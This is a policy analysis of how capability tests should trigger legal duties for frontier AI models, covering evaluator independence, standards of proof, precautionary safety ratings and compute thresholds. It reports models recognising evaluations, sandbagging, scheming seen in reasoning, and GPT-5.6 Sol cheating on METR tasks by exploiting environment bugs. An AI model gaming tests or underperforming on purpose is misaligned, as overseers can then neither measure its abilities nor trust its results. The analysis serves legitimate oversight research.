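Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the consultancy's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

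Refusing payment only partly frees an evaluator from dependence on the developer. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI still pays for the computing power, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Unless evaluators have a legal right of access, even unpaid ones need the developer's permission to do another evaluation.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Nine months later, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no comparable percentage. Researchers usually detect awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so such figures may miss cases where the model is aware but does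 not write that down.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of tendency and tests of capability differently. In a test of tendency, the model may behave well because it recognises the test, so the result is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A capability test needs the model to try its best, and a model that recognises the test may do so. Awareness makes the score too low only if the model also underperforms on purpose, for instance because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

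OpenAI wrote in 2025 that assessors had identified cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or scheming by reading models' reasoning, but it did not say how many or how serious they were. There appears to be no public example of a released model that stayed below a legal or company threshold by hiding a dangerous capability.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes three ways a developer can argue that its model was not sandbagging. The developer can show that the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitor it for signs of sandbagging during the test, or take measures to prevent sandbagging, such as training the model on examples of the best possible performance. The first argument becomes less plausible as models improve, and the second depends on monitoring that the model cannot fool.

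### The GPT-5.6 Sol result

A model can also make a score hard to interpret by exploiting the test. METR set out to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

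METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last estimate is far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

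No rule for scoring cheating is clearly right, and the choice can change whether a regulatory duty applies. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the evaluator discards those tasks. With a threshold of 60%, the duty would apply under the second and third rules but not the first.

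METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can be too lenient for a danger threshold. The model may have been able to solve some of the 30 tasks properly, but the test didn't show whether it could. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, because a real project may contain no bug to exploit. If the threshold concerns hacking, however, the ability to find and exploit a flaw in the test software is itself relevant evidence.

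METR, the outside evaluator, still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own measurement had failed, so it had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. METR says that pre-release testing cannot settle whether they had without deep access to the company's internal systems.

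### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would be licensed, but developers would still hire them. A regulator could go further by assigning the evaluator and paying it from a levy on the industry.

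Independence does not improve the tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. An independent evaluator with a poor biology test will honestly report a false negative.

Deeper access helps whether the developer or the model is the source of low scores, since an evaluator who can fine-tune the model depends less on the developer's effort and the model's cooperation. But even AL3 access would not let an evaluator rule out deception by the company, which could supply a weaker version of the model or withhold an unfavorable internal report. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. They say an auditor could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and they consider the top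 two levels not yet feasible.

Regulators could also require developers to disclose how hard they tried to elicit a model's capabilities. A useful record would include the version tested, the tools and token budget, the number of attempts, the staff time and every run, including abandoned ones. If developers also had to state in advance how many runs would count, they could no longer repeat only the tests that gave high results. The EU code already requires developers to describe their elicitation in the confidential Model Report, but SB 53 does not. Disclosure doesn't ensure a good test, because a company can spend a lot of money on a badly designed one. Publishing every detail could also teach attackers how to get more out of a model, so some details should go only to the regulator.

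SB 53 penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty would apply to a company that invented a score or concealed a high one, but would be less effective against a company that ran a weak test and described it accurately. For example, a developer that writes "the model solved 12% of our tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens" has told the truth, even if a larger budget would have produced 40%.

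Employees are the people most likely to know that a team chose the smaller budget to keep the score down. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.

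Whoever is right about the dismissals, the case shows a gap in SB 53's whistleblower protection, which covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Private evaluators do not appear to be covered, so an employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a deliberately weak test may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

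## How sure a regulator must be before a duty applies

Regulators will often have to act on doubtful test results, because a test can miss a capability and the developer running it may prefer a low score. A law that relies on such results therefore needs an evidentiary bar, meaning a rule about how strong the evidence must be before a duty applies and who must produce it. Setting the bar involves four choices:

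- who has to prove their case (the burden of proof);
- how probable the capability has to be (the standard of proof);
- what happens when the result is inconclusive;
- who makes the decision.

The same evidence can lead to opposite outcomes, depending on who has the burden of proof and how sure they must be. Suppose a model still has a 9.5% chance of having a dangerous capability after testing. The duty applies if the developer has to show that the chance is below 5%, but not if the regulator has to show that the model more likely than not has the capability.

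### Who has to prove what

The EU mostly puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that wants to keep a large model out of the systemic-risk class has to substantiate its arguments. Under the voluntary code of practice, a signatory may proceed only once it has found the risks acceptable, so a company with no convincing evidence either way can't go ahead. Samwald and colleagues extend this requirement to the near future, so a signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

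The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would put the burden of proof on the government when it wants to suspend a model. The Secretary of Commerce would need "adequate evidence" at a hearing, but the bill does not define that term. Elsewhere it uses a recognised standard. Anyone suing a verifier over a death or serious injury would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", which American courts place well above more likely than not. A court would probably read "adequate evidence" as a lower standard than that.

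Under California's SB 53, the attorney general has to prove a violation, but can do so by showing that a company broke its own framework, without proving that its model is dangerous. If a framework promises safeguards whenever the company can't rule out a capability, the state has to show only that the company couldn't rule it out and didn't provide the safeguards.

The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the model, the test records and the staff, so they can produce evidence more easily than a regulator can. But no developer can prove with certainty that a capability is absent. A law that required certainty would impose the duty on every model, whatever its test results, so putting the burden on developers makes sense only if they can meet the standard of proof.

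### Weighing the two mistakes

A regulator can derive a standard of proof from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, C_F the cost of a needless duty and C_M the cost of a missed danger. Applying the duty is a mistake if the capability is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. Not applying it is a mistake if the capability is present, so its expected cost is *p* × C_M. The regulator should apply the duty when the second figure is larger, which happens when

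*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a needless duty does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 19, the duty applies when the probability of the capability is above 1/20, or 5%. In the earlier example, that probability was 9.5% after a negative result from the weaker test. The expected harm is then about 1.8 units without the duty and about 0.9 with it, so the duty applies despite the negative result. After a negative result from the more sensitive test, the probability was 2.6%. The expected harm is then about 0.5 units without the duty and about 1 with it, so the duty does not apply.

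C_M includes only the harm that the duty would prevent, so the bar is higher for a duty that prevents less, even when the danger is severe. If the required safeguards would stop only a quarter of the harm, C_M falls from 19 to 4.75 and the bar rises to about 17%. A 9.5% probability would then no longer justify them.

A regulator can also use the rule to check whether a test is worth running. Before any test, 20% of the models in the example had the capability. That is above the 5% bar, so the duty would already apply to an untested model. The weaker test changes the probability to 75% after a positive result or 9.5% after a negative one. Both are still above 5%, so the test can't affect the decision. For a negative result to lower the probability to 5%, a test with the same false positive rate would have to catch 80% of capable models. It would then miss 4 of the 20 capable models, or 5%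 of the 80 models it didn't flag.

Regulators could therefore require a minimum sensitivity as well as a pass mark. To estimate sensitivity safely, researchers can hide a harmless skill in a model and see whether testers find it, as in experiments with password-locked models.

Safety regulators sometimes weigh prevented harm more heavily than the cost of preventing it. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann connects the act's rules for high-risk systems to the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a company keeps reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. If a regulator following this principle counted prevented harm three times over, the bar in the example would fall from 5% to about 1.7%, and even the 2.6% probability would trigger the duty. Teichmann is discussing systems such as exam-grading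 software, so applying the principle to general-purpose models is only an analogy.

### Why reporting needs less evidence than suspension

How sure a regulator must be depends on the duty, because a mistaken report does much less harm than a mistaken suspension. Suppose reporting a worrying result to the regulator does 0.1 units of harm by taking up staff time, while failing to report a real danger does 9.9 units because officials lose time to prepare. The duty to report then applies once the probability of a real danger reaches 1%.

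Now suppose a needless suspension does 10 units of harm. The benefit of suspending is only the harm it prevents beyond what lighter measures would. If safeguards are already in place and suspension would prevent a further 15 units of harm, it is justified only when the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 10/25, or 40%. A 9.5% probability would then justify requiring a report and perhaps safeguards, but not suspending the model.

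A suspension also affects people who had no part in the dispute. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 in June 2026, customers around the world lost access to it. But if a developer is about to publish a model's weights, waiting for better evidence can also do harm, because the regulator can't undo the release. That raises C_M, so the regulator can be less sure before ordering a temporary stop.

Existing rules partly follow this logic. California requires large developers to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whatever the result, so the duty applies with effectively no minimum probability of harm. The FRONTIER Act would also require less evidence for a 45-day provisional order than for a 90-day final one. A mistaken order does less damage if it is shorter, so a lower standard of evidence is easier to defend, though losing a widely used model for 45 days would still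 be expensive.

### Can anyone estimate these costs?

The most obvious objection is that nobody can estimate these harms well. A catastrophe under SB 53 could mean 51 deaths or a pandemic, and nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack. The harm from a needless duty is also uncertain, since it includes products never built and research never done.

These uncertainties can change whether a duty applies. If one expert thinks a missed danger is 4 times as bad as a needless duty and another thinks it is 99 times as bad, the first would apply the duty when the probability of danger is above 20% and the second when it is above 1%. Both would apply it at 75% and neither would at 0.5%, but they would disagree at 2.6% and 9.5%, the probabilities left by the two negative tests.

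Any standard of proof implies how bad a needless duty is compared with a missed danger, even if the regulator never estimates the harm from either. A regulator that waits until a model more likely than not has a capability treats the two mistakes as equally bad. One that waits for 95% certainty treats a needless duty as 19 times worse than a missed danger. Few legislators would defend that ratio for a duty to add a filter against biological weapons.

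Officials can also disagree about how likely a model is to have the capability before it is tested. Suppose two officials accept the more sensitive test and the 5% bar, but one thinks 20% of comparable models have the capability and the other thinks 50% do. After the same negative result, the first official's estimate falls to 2.6%, which is below the bar, and the second's falls to 9.5%, which is above it.

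The formula is therefore more useful for comparing duties and exposing assumptions than for calculating an exact bar. A regulator could publish a range of plausible cost ratios, which would produce a range of bars. If a probability fell inside that range, the regulator could treat the case as unresolved and respond with inexpensive duties and more testing.

The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to weigh the probability and size of a model's benefits against those of its catastrophic risk. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, subject to the Commerce Department's minimum requirements. Two licensed verifiers might therefore weigh the same evidence differently, and a developer could hire the one it expected to be more lenient.

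### Who decides

The person deciding may not bear the consequences of both kinds of mistake. A developer pays for a needless safeguard, but strangers suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. If a developer expects to bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, its threshold in the example rises from 5% to 1/2.9, or about 34%. An official who expects to be blamed for a disaster, but much less for delaying a product, might have the opposite bias and act on a probability far below 5%.

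Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could lose their licences for approving an unsafe model, but the bill doesn't list raising a false alarm as a ground for losing one. It also protects them from most lawsuits. They would have good reason to be cautious, but also a reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses and pays them.

Technical experts are best placed to estimate the probability that a model has a capability. How high that probability must be before a duty applies is a political question, because the answer depends on how a society values safety, innovation and access. Somebody accountable to the public should therefore decide it, preferably before seeing the evaluation result. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would both estimate the probability and set the bar. The Secretary would have to consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security but could act without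 that official's agreement.

The voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409 also gives both roles to one official, the director of the National Security Agency. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the process can catch technical errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers' money and already have secure facilities, though another assessor would add time and expense. The centres could check a disputed score, but officials would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

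### Three legal wordings

Legislators rarely state a probability. They use phrases that leave room for judgement, and these phrases serve different purposes.

| Wording | Source and status | What it governs | What a test would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "conclusively ruled out" | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Whether a provider may use methods below the state of the art | That the systemic risk is absent, with almost no doubt |
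| "foreseeable and material risk" | California's SB 53 (enacted) | Which dangers count as catastrophic risks | That the model could contribute to severe harm in a way that is predictable and not trivial |
| "imminent catastrophic risk" | FRONTIER Act (bill) | When the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model | That a serious danger exists now or is about to, given who can use the model and how |

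The European phrase appears in a recital of the code about how advanced a provider's methods must be. It doesn't determine whether a provider must add safeguards or withhold a model, even though it seems to demand the most certainty. A signatory will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a company might want to replace an expensive human trial with a set of basic biology questions. It might be able to do so if the model failed nearly all of them, but middling scores would leave too much doubt.

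The decision to proceed depends instead on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for error. This standard is lower than conclusive proof of absence, but the code doesn't specify a probability. Another recital calls for the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment, and for providers to consider trends in adoption and development when they identify risks. A negative result for today's model would therefore count for less if similar models were improving quickly.

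California's wording is easier to satisfy. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a framework must cover thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. The act's word "foreseeable" suggests that a well-informed developer could anticipate the danger, and "material" suggests that the risk is large enough to matter, but the act doesn't give a number for either. A 5% chance that a model could help somebody cause a pandemic would probably be material, so a test doesn't have to prove that a capability is present. But these words define which dangers the framework must address, while the company's own threshold still determines when a particular safeguard becomes mandatory.

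The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts that law's wording with the stricter wording of New York's RAISE Act as proposed, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In ordinary English this suggests that harm is likely, so a developer whose model had a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe would have a much better defence under the New York wording.

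The FRONTIER Act would reuse California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" and add the word "imminent", which limits when the risk must arise but not how probable it must be. Under a literal reading, a 5% risk that exists today could qualify, while a 90% risk from a model due next year might not. The bill sets no explicit probability for its most drastic measure, so the courts would have to set a threshold.

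A capability result would also be only part of the evidence for an order. A test might show that a model without safeguards can break into hospital networks, but if the developer has kept the model on an isolated computer, the result doesn't show that an attack is near. The Secretary would still need evidence about access, security and the people or models likely to cause harm.

### Treating an unresolved result as positive

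When tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator can treat the result as negative, treat it as positive, or impose a temporary duty while testing continues. Leading developers have often applied safeguards as if the result were positive, while acknowledging that they haven't proved the model has the capability.

This fits the decision rule when missing a danger would be much worse than applying safeguards unnecessarily. But "cannot rule out" could describe a 30% probability or a 0.1% one, so it does not set a standard of proof. Since no test can reduce the probability to zero, a developer who took the phrase literally would have to apply every safeguard to every model. In practice, developers have to decide what probability is low enough to ignore, and they seldom state it.

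### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which set stricter protections than it had used before. Its policy required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) said the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but could not rule it out.

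Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any other model they had tested.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that gave an ambiguous result. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no comparable trial at the six other companies it reviewed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

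According to *Primers • Claude 4*, an online summary of the model's system card, the internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The ratio was 2.53, below Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule out needing ASL-3.

The result's closeness to the limit supports that judgement. The internet group scored 25%, so the limit of 2.8 times that score was 70%, which is within the Opus 4 group's range of 50% to 76%. The baseline was also uncertain. If the internet group had scored 20%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the limit. The blog post *Claude 4 You* points out another flaw in using ratios, which is that a fivefold improvement on 25% would be an impossible 125%. Anthropic could make its threshold less dependent on a small control group by also setting a minimum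 score or a minimum increase in percentage points.

The test results were only one reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protection, even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected to improve them through use. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk.

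Anthropic then added classifiers to block dangerous biological requests and answers, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and tightened the security of the model's weights. It called the decision provisional and said it might return to the earlier protections if further study showed they were enough. Anthropic found that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved more modestly and did not approach the ASL-3 threshold. Sonnet 4's ratio in the trial was 1.70. Anthropic's rule therefore led to different decisions for two models in the same generation.

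Anthropic's wording was less precise than its trial. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg quote the company's statement that "clearly ruling out" the danger was not possible, and ask how it reached that conclusion. Anthropic later wrote that it could no longer "confidently" rule out that its best model would help such people. An outsider can't tell from either adverb whether the company would accept a 1% or a 10% probability.

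### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI used the same approach in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. The company treated it as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and its *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

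The rating still had practical consequences. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated its safeguards. The system refused prompts that might help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI flagged suspicious requests for expert review. Another employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating the following month, and its *GPT-5* repeats the explanation almost word for word. In February 2026, OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex.

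The Midas Project's complaint about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex shows a problem for any law that relies on company policies. A company might argue that a precautionary rating is voluntary, so omitting one of the usual safeguards doesn't break its framework. It could then take credit for caution while choosing which parts of the duty to accept. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to specify whether all the requirements for a model rated "High" also apply to one "treated as High".

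### From doubt to a finding

OpenAI restricted internal work on 7 August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating 25 days later, after its experts had obtained working attacks on hardened targets.

The sequence is a good model for a legal duty because doubt led to a quick, reversible precaution and stronger evidence led to a formal classification. In biology, where testers can't safely carry out the dangerous act, a precautionary rating may last much longer without anybody confirming or disproving it. A law could set a review date, but it would have to specify what happens if the evidence is still unclear by then.

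Another way to deal with uncertainty is to compare a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already assessed as very low, and that the company found no new worrying alignment properties. This comparison is easier than assessing the risk from scratch, but the conclusion depends on the assessment of Fable 5 being right. A new model could also be more capable in one dangerous field without being more capable overall, so regulators should require a separate comparison for each dangerous field.

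### Does precaution make the trigger meaningless?

Supporters of precaution argue that tests are much better at proving that a model has a dangerous capability than proving that it lacks one, so waiting for proof leaves some dangerous models without safeguards. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. It calls this kind of precaution essential for reducing the risks of new technology. Early safeguards also give developers practice before the danger is certain, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for adopting ASL-3 when it did.

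The opposing argument is that developers can't rule out dangerous capabilities in any strong model, so a precautionary trigger applies to all of them. OpenAI's nearly identical explanations for its ratings of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 lend this some support. If every new flagship model gets the same rating, a regulator could save money by dropping the test and applying the duty to every model above a certain size.

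An automatic rating also leaves a company little reason to pay for a better trial, because the company will have to add the safeguards anyway. Safeguards have drawbacks even when they work. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 classifiers to block some legitimate requests and use extra computing power, though it considered both effects limited.

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 models, 20 of which have the dangerous capability, and counts each needless duty as 1 unit of harm and each missed dangerous model as 19. If it acts only on positive results from the weaker test, it imposes 4 needless duties and misses 8 dangerous models, for a total of 156 units. If it applies the duty to all 100 models, it imposes 80 needless duties and misses no dangerous models, for a total of 80. In this example, applying the duty to every model is better than relying on the weaker test, even though it doesn't distinguish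 between models.

The more sensitive test does better than either, with 4 needless duties and 2 missed dangers for a total loss of 42, and it frees 78 models from the duty. The critics are right that a precautionary rule based on a weak test gives regulators no information about individual models, but requiring proof of danger would make matters worse. A better remedy is to exempt developers whose model passes a test sensitive enough to bring the probability of danger below the bar, which would also give them a reason to improve their tests.

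Applying the duty to nearly every model may also be correct. If 80 of the 100 models had the capability, a model that tested negative on even the more sensitive test would still have about a 30% chance of having it, far above the 5% bar. The duty should then be routine, and regulators should concentrate their testing on the next threshold. Anthropic did this to some extent in 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution but determined that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4.

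This defence works only if the safeguards are effective. A blog post about OpenAI's system, *ChatGPT Agent*, argues that the company's High security standard is so vague that outsiders can't disprove a claim to have met it. If so, a company can declare a precautionary rating with little burden on itself and little benefit to anyone else. The regulator has to check the safeguards as carefully as the rating.

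Precautionary duties also need a way to end. Anthropic left open a return to its earlier protections but didn't commit to a particular test result or date. The FRONTIER Act would be more exact about suspension orders, which would state the criteria for lifting them. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift an order under those criteria. The bill doesn't specify who must prove the criteria have been met, so an inconclusive retest could restart the same argument.

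### Defending a negative result

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes a way to decide which negative results to trust. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list the assumptions behind a claim that a model is safe and give reasons for each. Independent experts would review the reasons. Developers would publish the list unless doing so would reveal new methods of attack.

For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions. The developer must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. A model that fails the test must also be one that would fail at the dangerous task. The testers must have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

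A company's reasoning would give reviewers much more to question than a bare score. Suppose a company claims that its model can't help a novice produce a virus because it writes poor laboratory protocols. Reviewers might object that the novice could get a protocol elsewhere and use the model only to work out from photographs why an experiment had failed. The company would then have to test whether the model could help in that way or explain why it wouldn't matter.

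Barnett and Thiergart find the third assumption easier to justify for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own. Testers can give themselves an advantage over human attackers by fine-tuning the model and removing its refusals, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see how a developer could show that testers had done this.

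Forecasts about future models need even more support. A developer would have to show, among other things, that it is tracking everything that makes models more capable and can predict the effects accurately. Barnett and Thiergart note that forecasters have no established record of success, and that there may be too few generations of models to build that record before a dangerous model arrives.

Small doubts about several assumptions can add up. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the three main assumptions and treat them as independent. The chance that at least one is wrong is then about 14%. If a failed assumption makes the test worthless, the probability of the capability returns to its original 20% in those cases. Combined with the 2.6% that the more sensitive test leaves when all three hold, this gives an overall probability of just over 5%, enough to trigger the duty in the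 example. With 96% confidence in each assumption, the overall probability would be about 4.6% and the duty would not apply. No reviewer can judge an assumption to within one percentage point, so a developer this close to the bar should expect to do more testing.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators halt development if a developer's assumptions are poorly justified, and for high-risk systems they want the assumptions to hold with very high probability. But they also believe developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. Applied strictly, their rule could stop most work on advanced models even where no test had found a danger. Some supporters may want that, but test results would then have little influence on whether development stops.

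A regulator could adopt the declarations without the automatic halt. If a developer failed to justify an assumption, officials would disregard the negative result and return to the probability they had assigned before the test. In the example, that probability is 20%, high enough to require a report and extra safeguards but too low to justify suspending the model.

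## Whether duties should depend on test results at all

If developers can rarely justify a negative result, legislators might do better to base duties on something other than tests. The case for using capability tests has three premises:

1. Duties should apply where the danger is.
2. Capability tests measure danger more directly than any available substitute.
3. The tests are reliable enough, and come early enough, for the duties that depend on them.

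Critics dispute all three, and their objections have led to proposals for other triggers.

### Estimated risk instead of capability

The danger a model poses depends on its capabilities and, as CSIS argues, on the money, skills and materials an attacker already has. It also depends on safeguards and access, since a model that can plan an attack adds little danger if nobody hostile can use it. Legislators could therefore set a threshold for estimated risk and treat capability as one input.

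Models can rank in opposite orders under the two kinds of threshold. Suppose 100 people a year would attempt a certain attack, and compare a powerful model behind strong safeguards with a weaker one whose weights anyone can download.

| | Guarded model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 100 | 100 |
| Share who get the model to help | 1% | 100% |
| Increase in their chance of success | 20 points | 2 points |
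| Extra successful attacks a year | 0.2 | 2 |

A capability threshold of 10 points would catch only the guarded model, although the downloadable one leads to ten times as many attacks.

But the third row of the table is itself a capability result, so a risk threshold still requires the capability test. The first row is close to a guess, and if 1,000 people would attempt an attack instead of 100, both risk estimates rise tenfold. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat a capability test, but they can't count the people who would attempt an attack. A developer could also stay below a risk threshold by assuming fewer attackers or better safeguards. Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates track danger better than computation does, but they consider them much harder to measure.

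Risk estimates are more useful for deciding what to do about a model that has crossed a capability threshold. The EU code of practice uses them this way, with tiers based on capability and a separate decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Legislators could also deal with the downloadable model more simply by setting a lower capability threshold for models with public weights, since anyone can check whether a developer has published them.

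### Computation as a first filter

A law needs a trigger that developers can know in advance and regulators can check, even if tests measure danger more directly than computation does. Heim and Koessler argue that computation meets both requirements, whereas capability tests and risk estimates are for now too difficult to carry out early enough.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why computation was useful to regulators while most progress came from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Larger runs needed scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track. They could also use the known relationship between computation and performance to predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

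A filter also saves money. Transformer's 2024 opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter, every new model would need an expensive evaluation that only the largest companies could afford. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models a year and a full evaluation costs $300,000. Testing them all would cost $300 million, while testing only the 30 largest would cost $9 million.

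### Why computation has become a worse guide

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. Pistillo and colleagues cite research suggesting that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the computation about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two and a half years, far below California's threshold.

Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists this as one of several ways to get much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

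The split of computation between training stages has also changed. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining computation, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reported industry estimates that later stages used 10% to 20% of the total, and many observers expected that share to grow.

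Run-time computation is even harder to account for in a training-compute threshold. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it had more time to reason. Within months, a smaller successor, o3-mini, matched it in mathematics and coding. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that the token budget could determine whether a model completed a simulated network attack. Evaluators can give a model a larger token budget in a capability test, but its training compute stays the same whatever budget the user pays for.

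While the threshold misses some capable small models, it covers more and more large ones. Maldonado writes that Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations. She cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU has the same problem at its lower threshold of 10^25. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to this.

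The counting rules leave room for evasion. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), a developer allowed to leave out repeated computation and abandoned branches of training can keep substantial parts of its work out of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case, in which a model above the threshold helps discover a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. A law would have to specify whether the new model counts.

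These problems weaken computation more as a measure of danger than as a filter. The first model to reach a new level of ability will probably still come from an expensive training run, which should exceed the threshold. A cheaper model that reaches the same level a year or two later could fall below it.

As drafted, the FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggests letting the official lower it too. He also proposes covering any model that scores highly enough on at least one of a set of benchmarks chosen by the department, however much computation went into it.

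His proposal would add a cheap capability test to the filter. But somebody would have to run the benchmarks on smaller models, and their developers would have little reason to volunteer. Government testers could test publicly available models, but they would identify a dangerous one only after its release.

### Covering large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage on characteristics of the company, regardless of its models' computation or test scores. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

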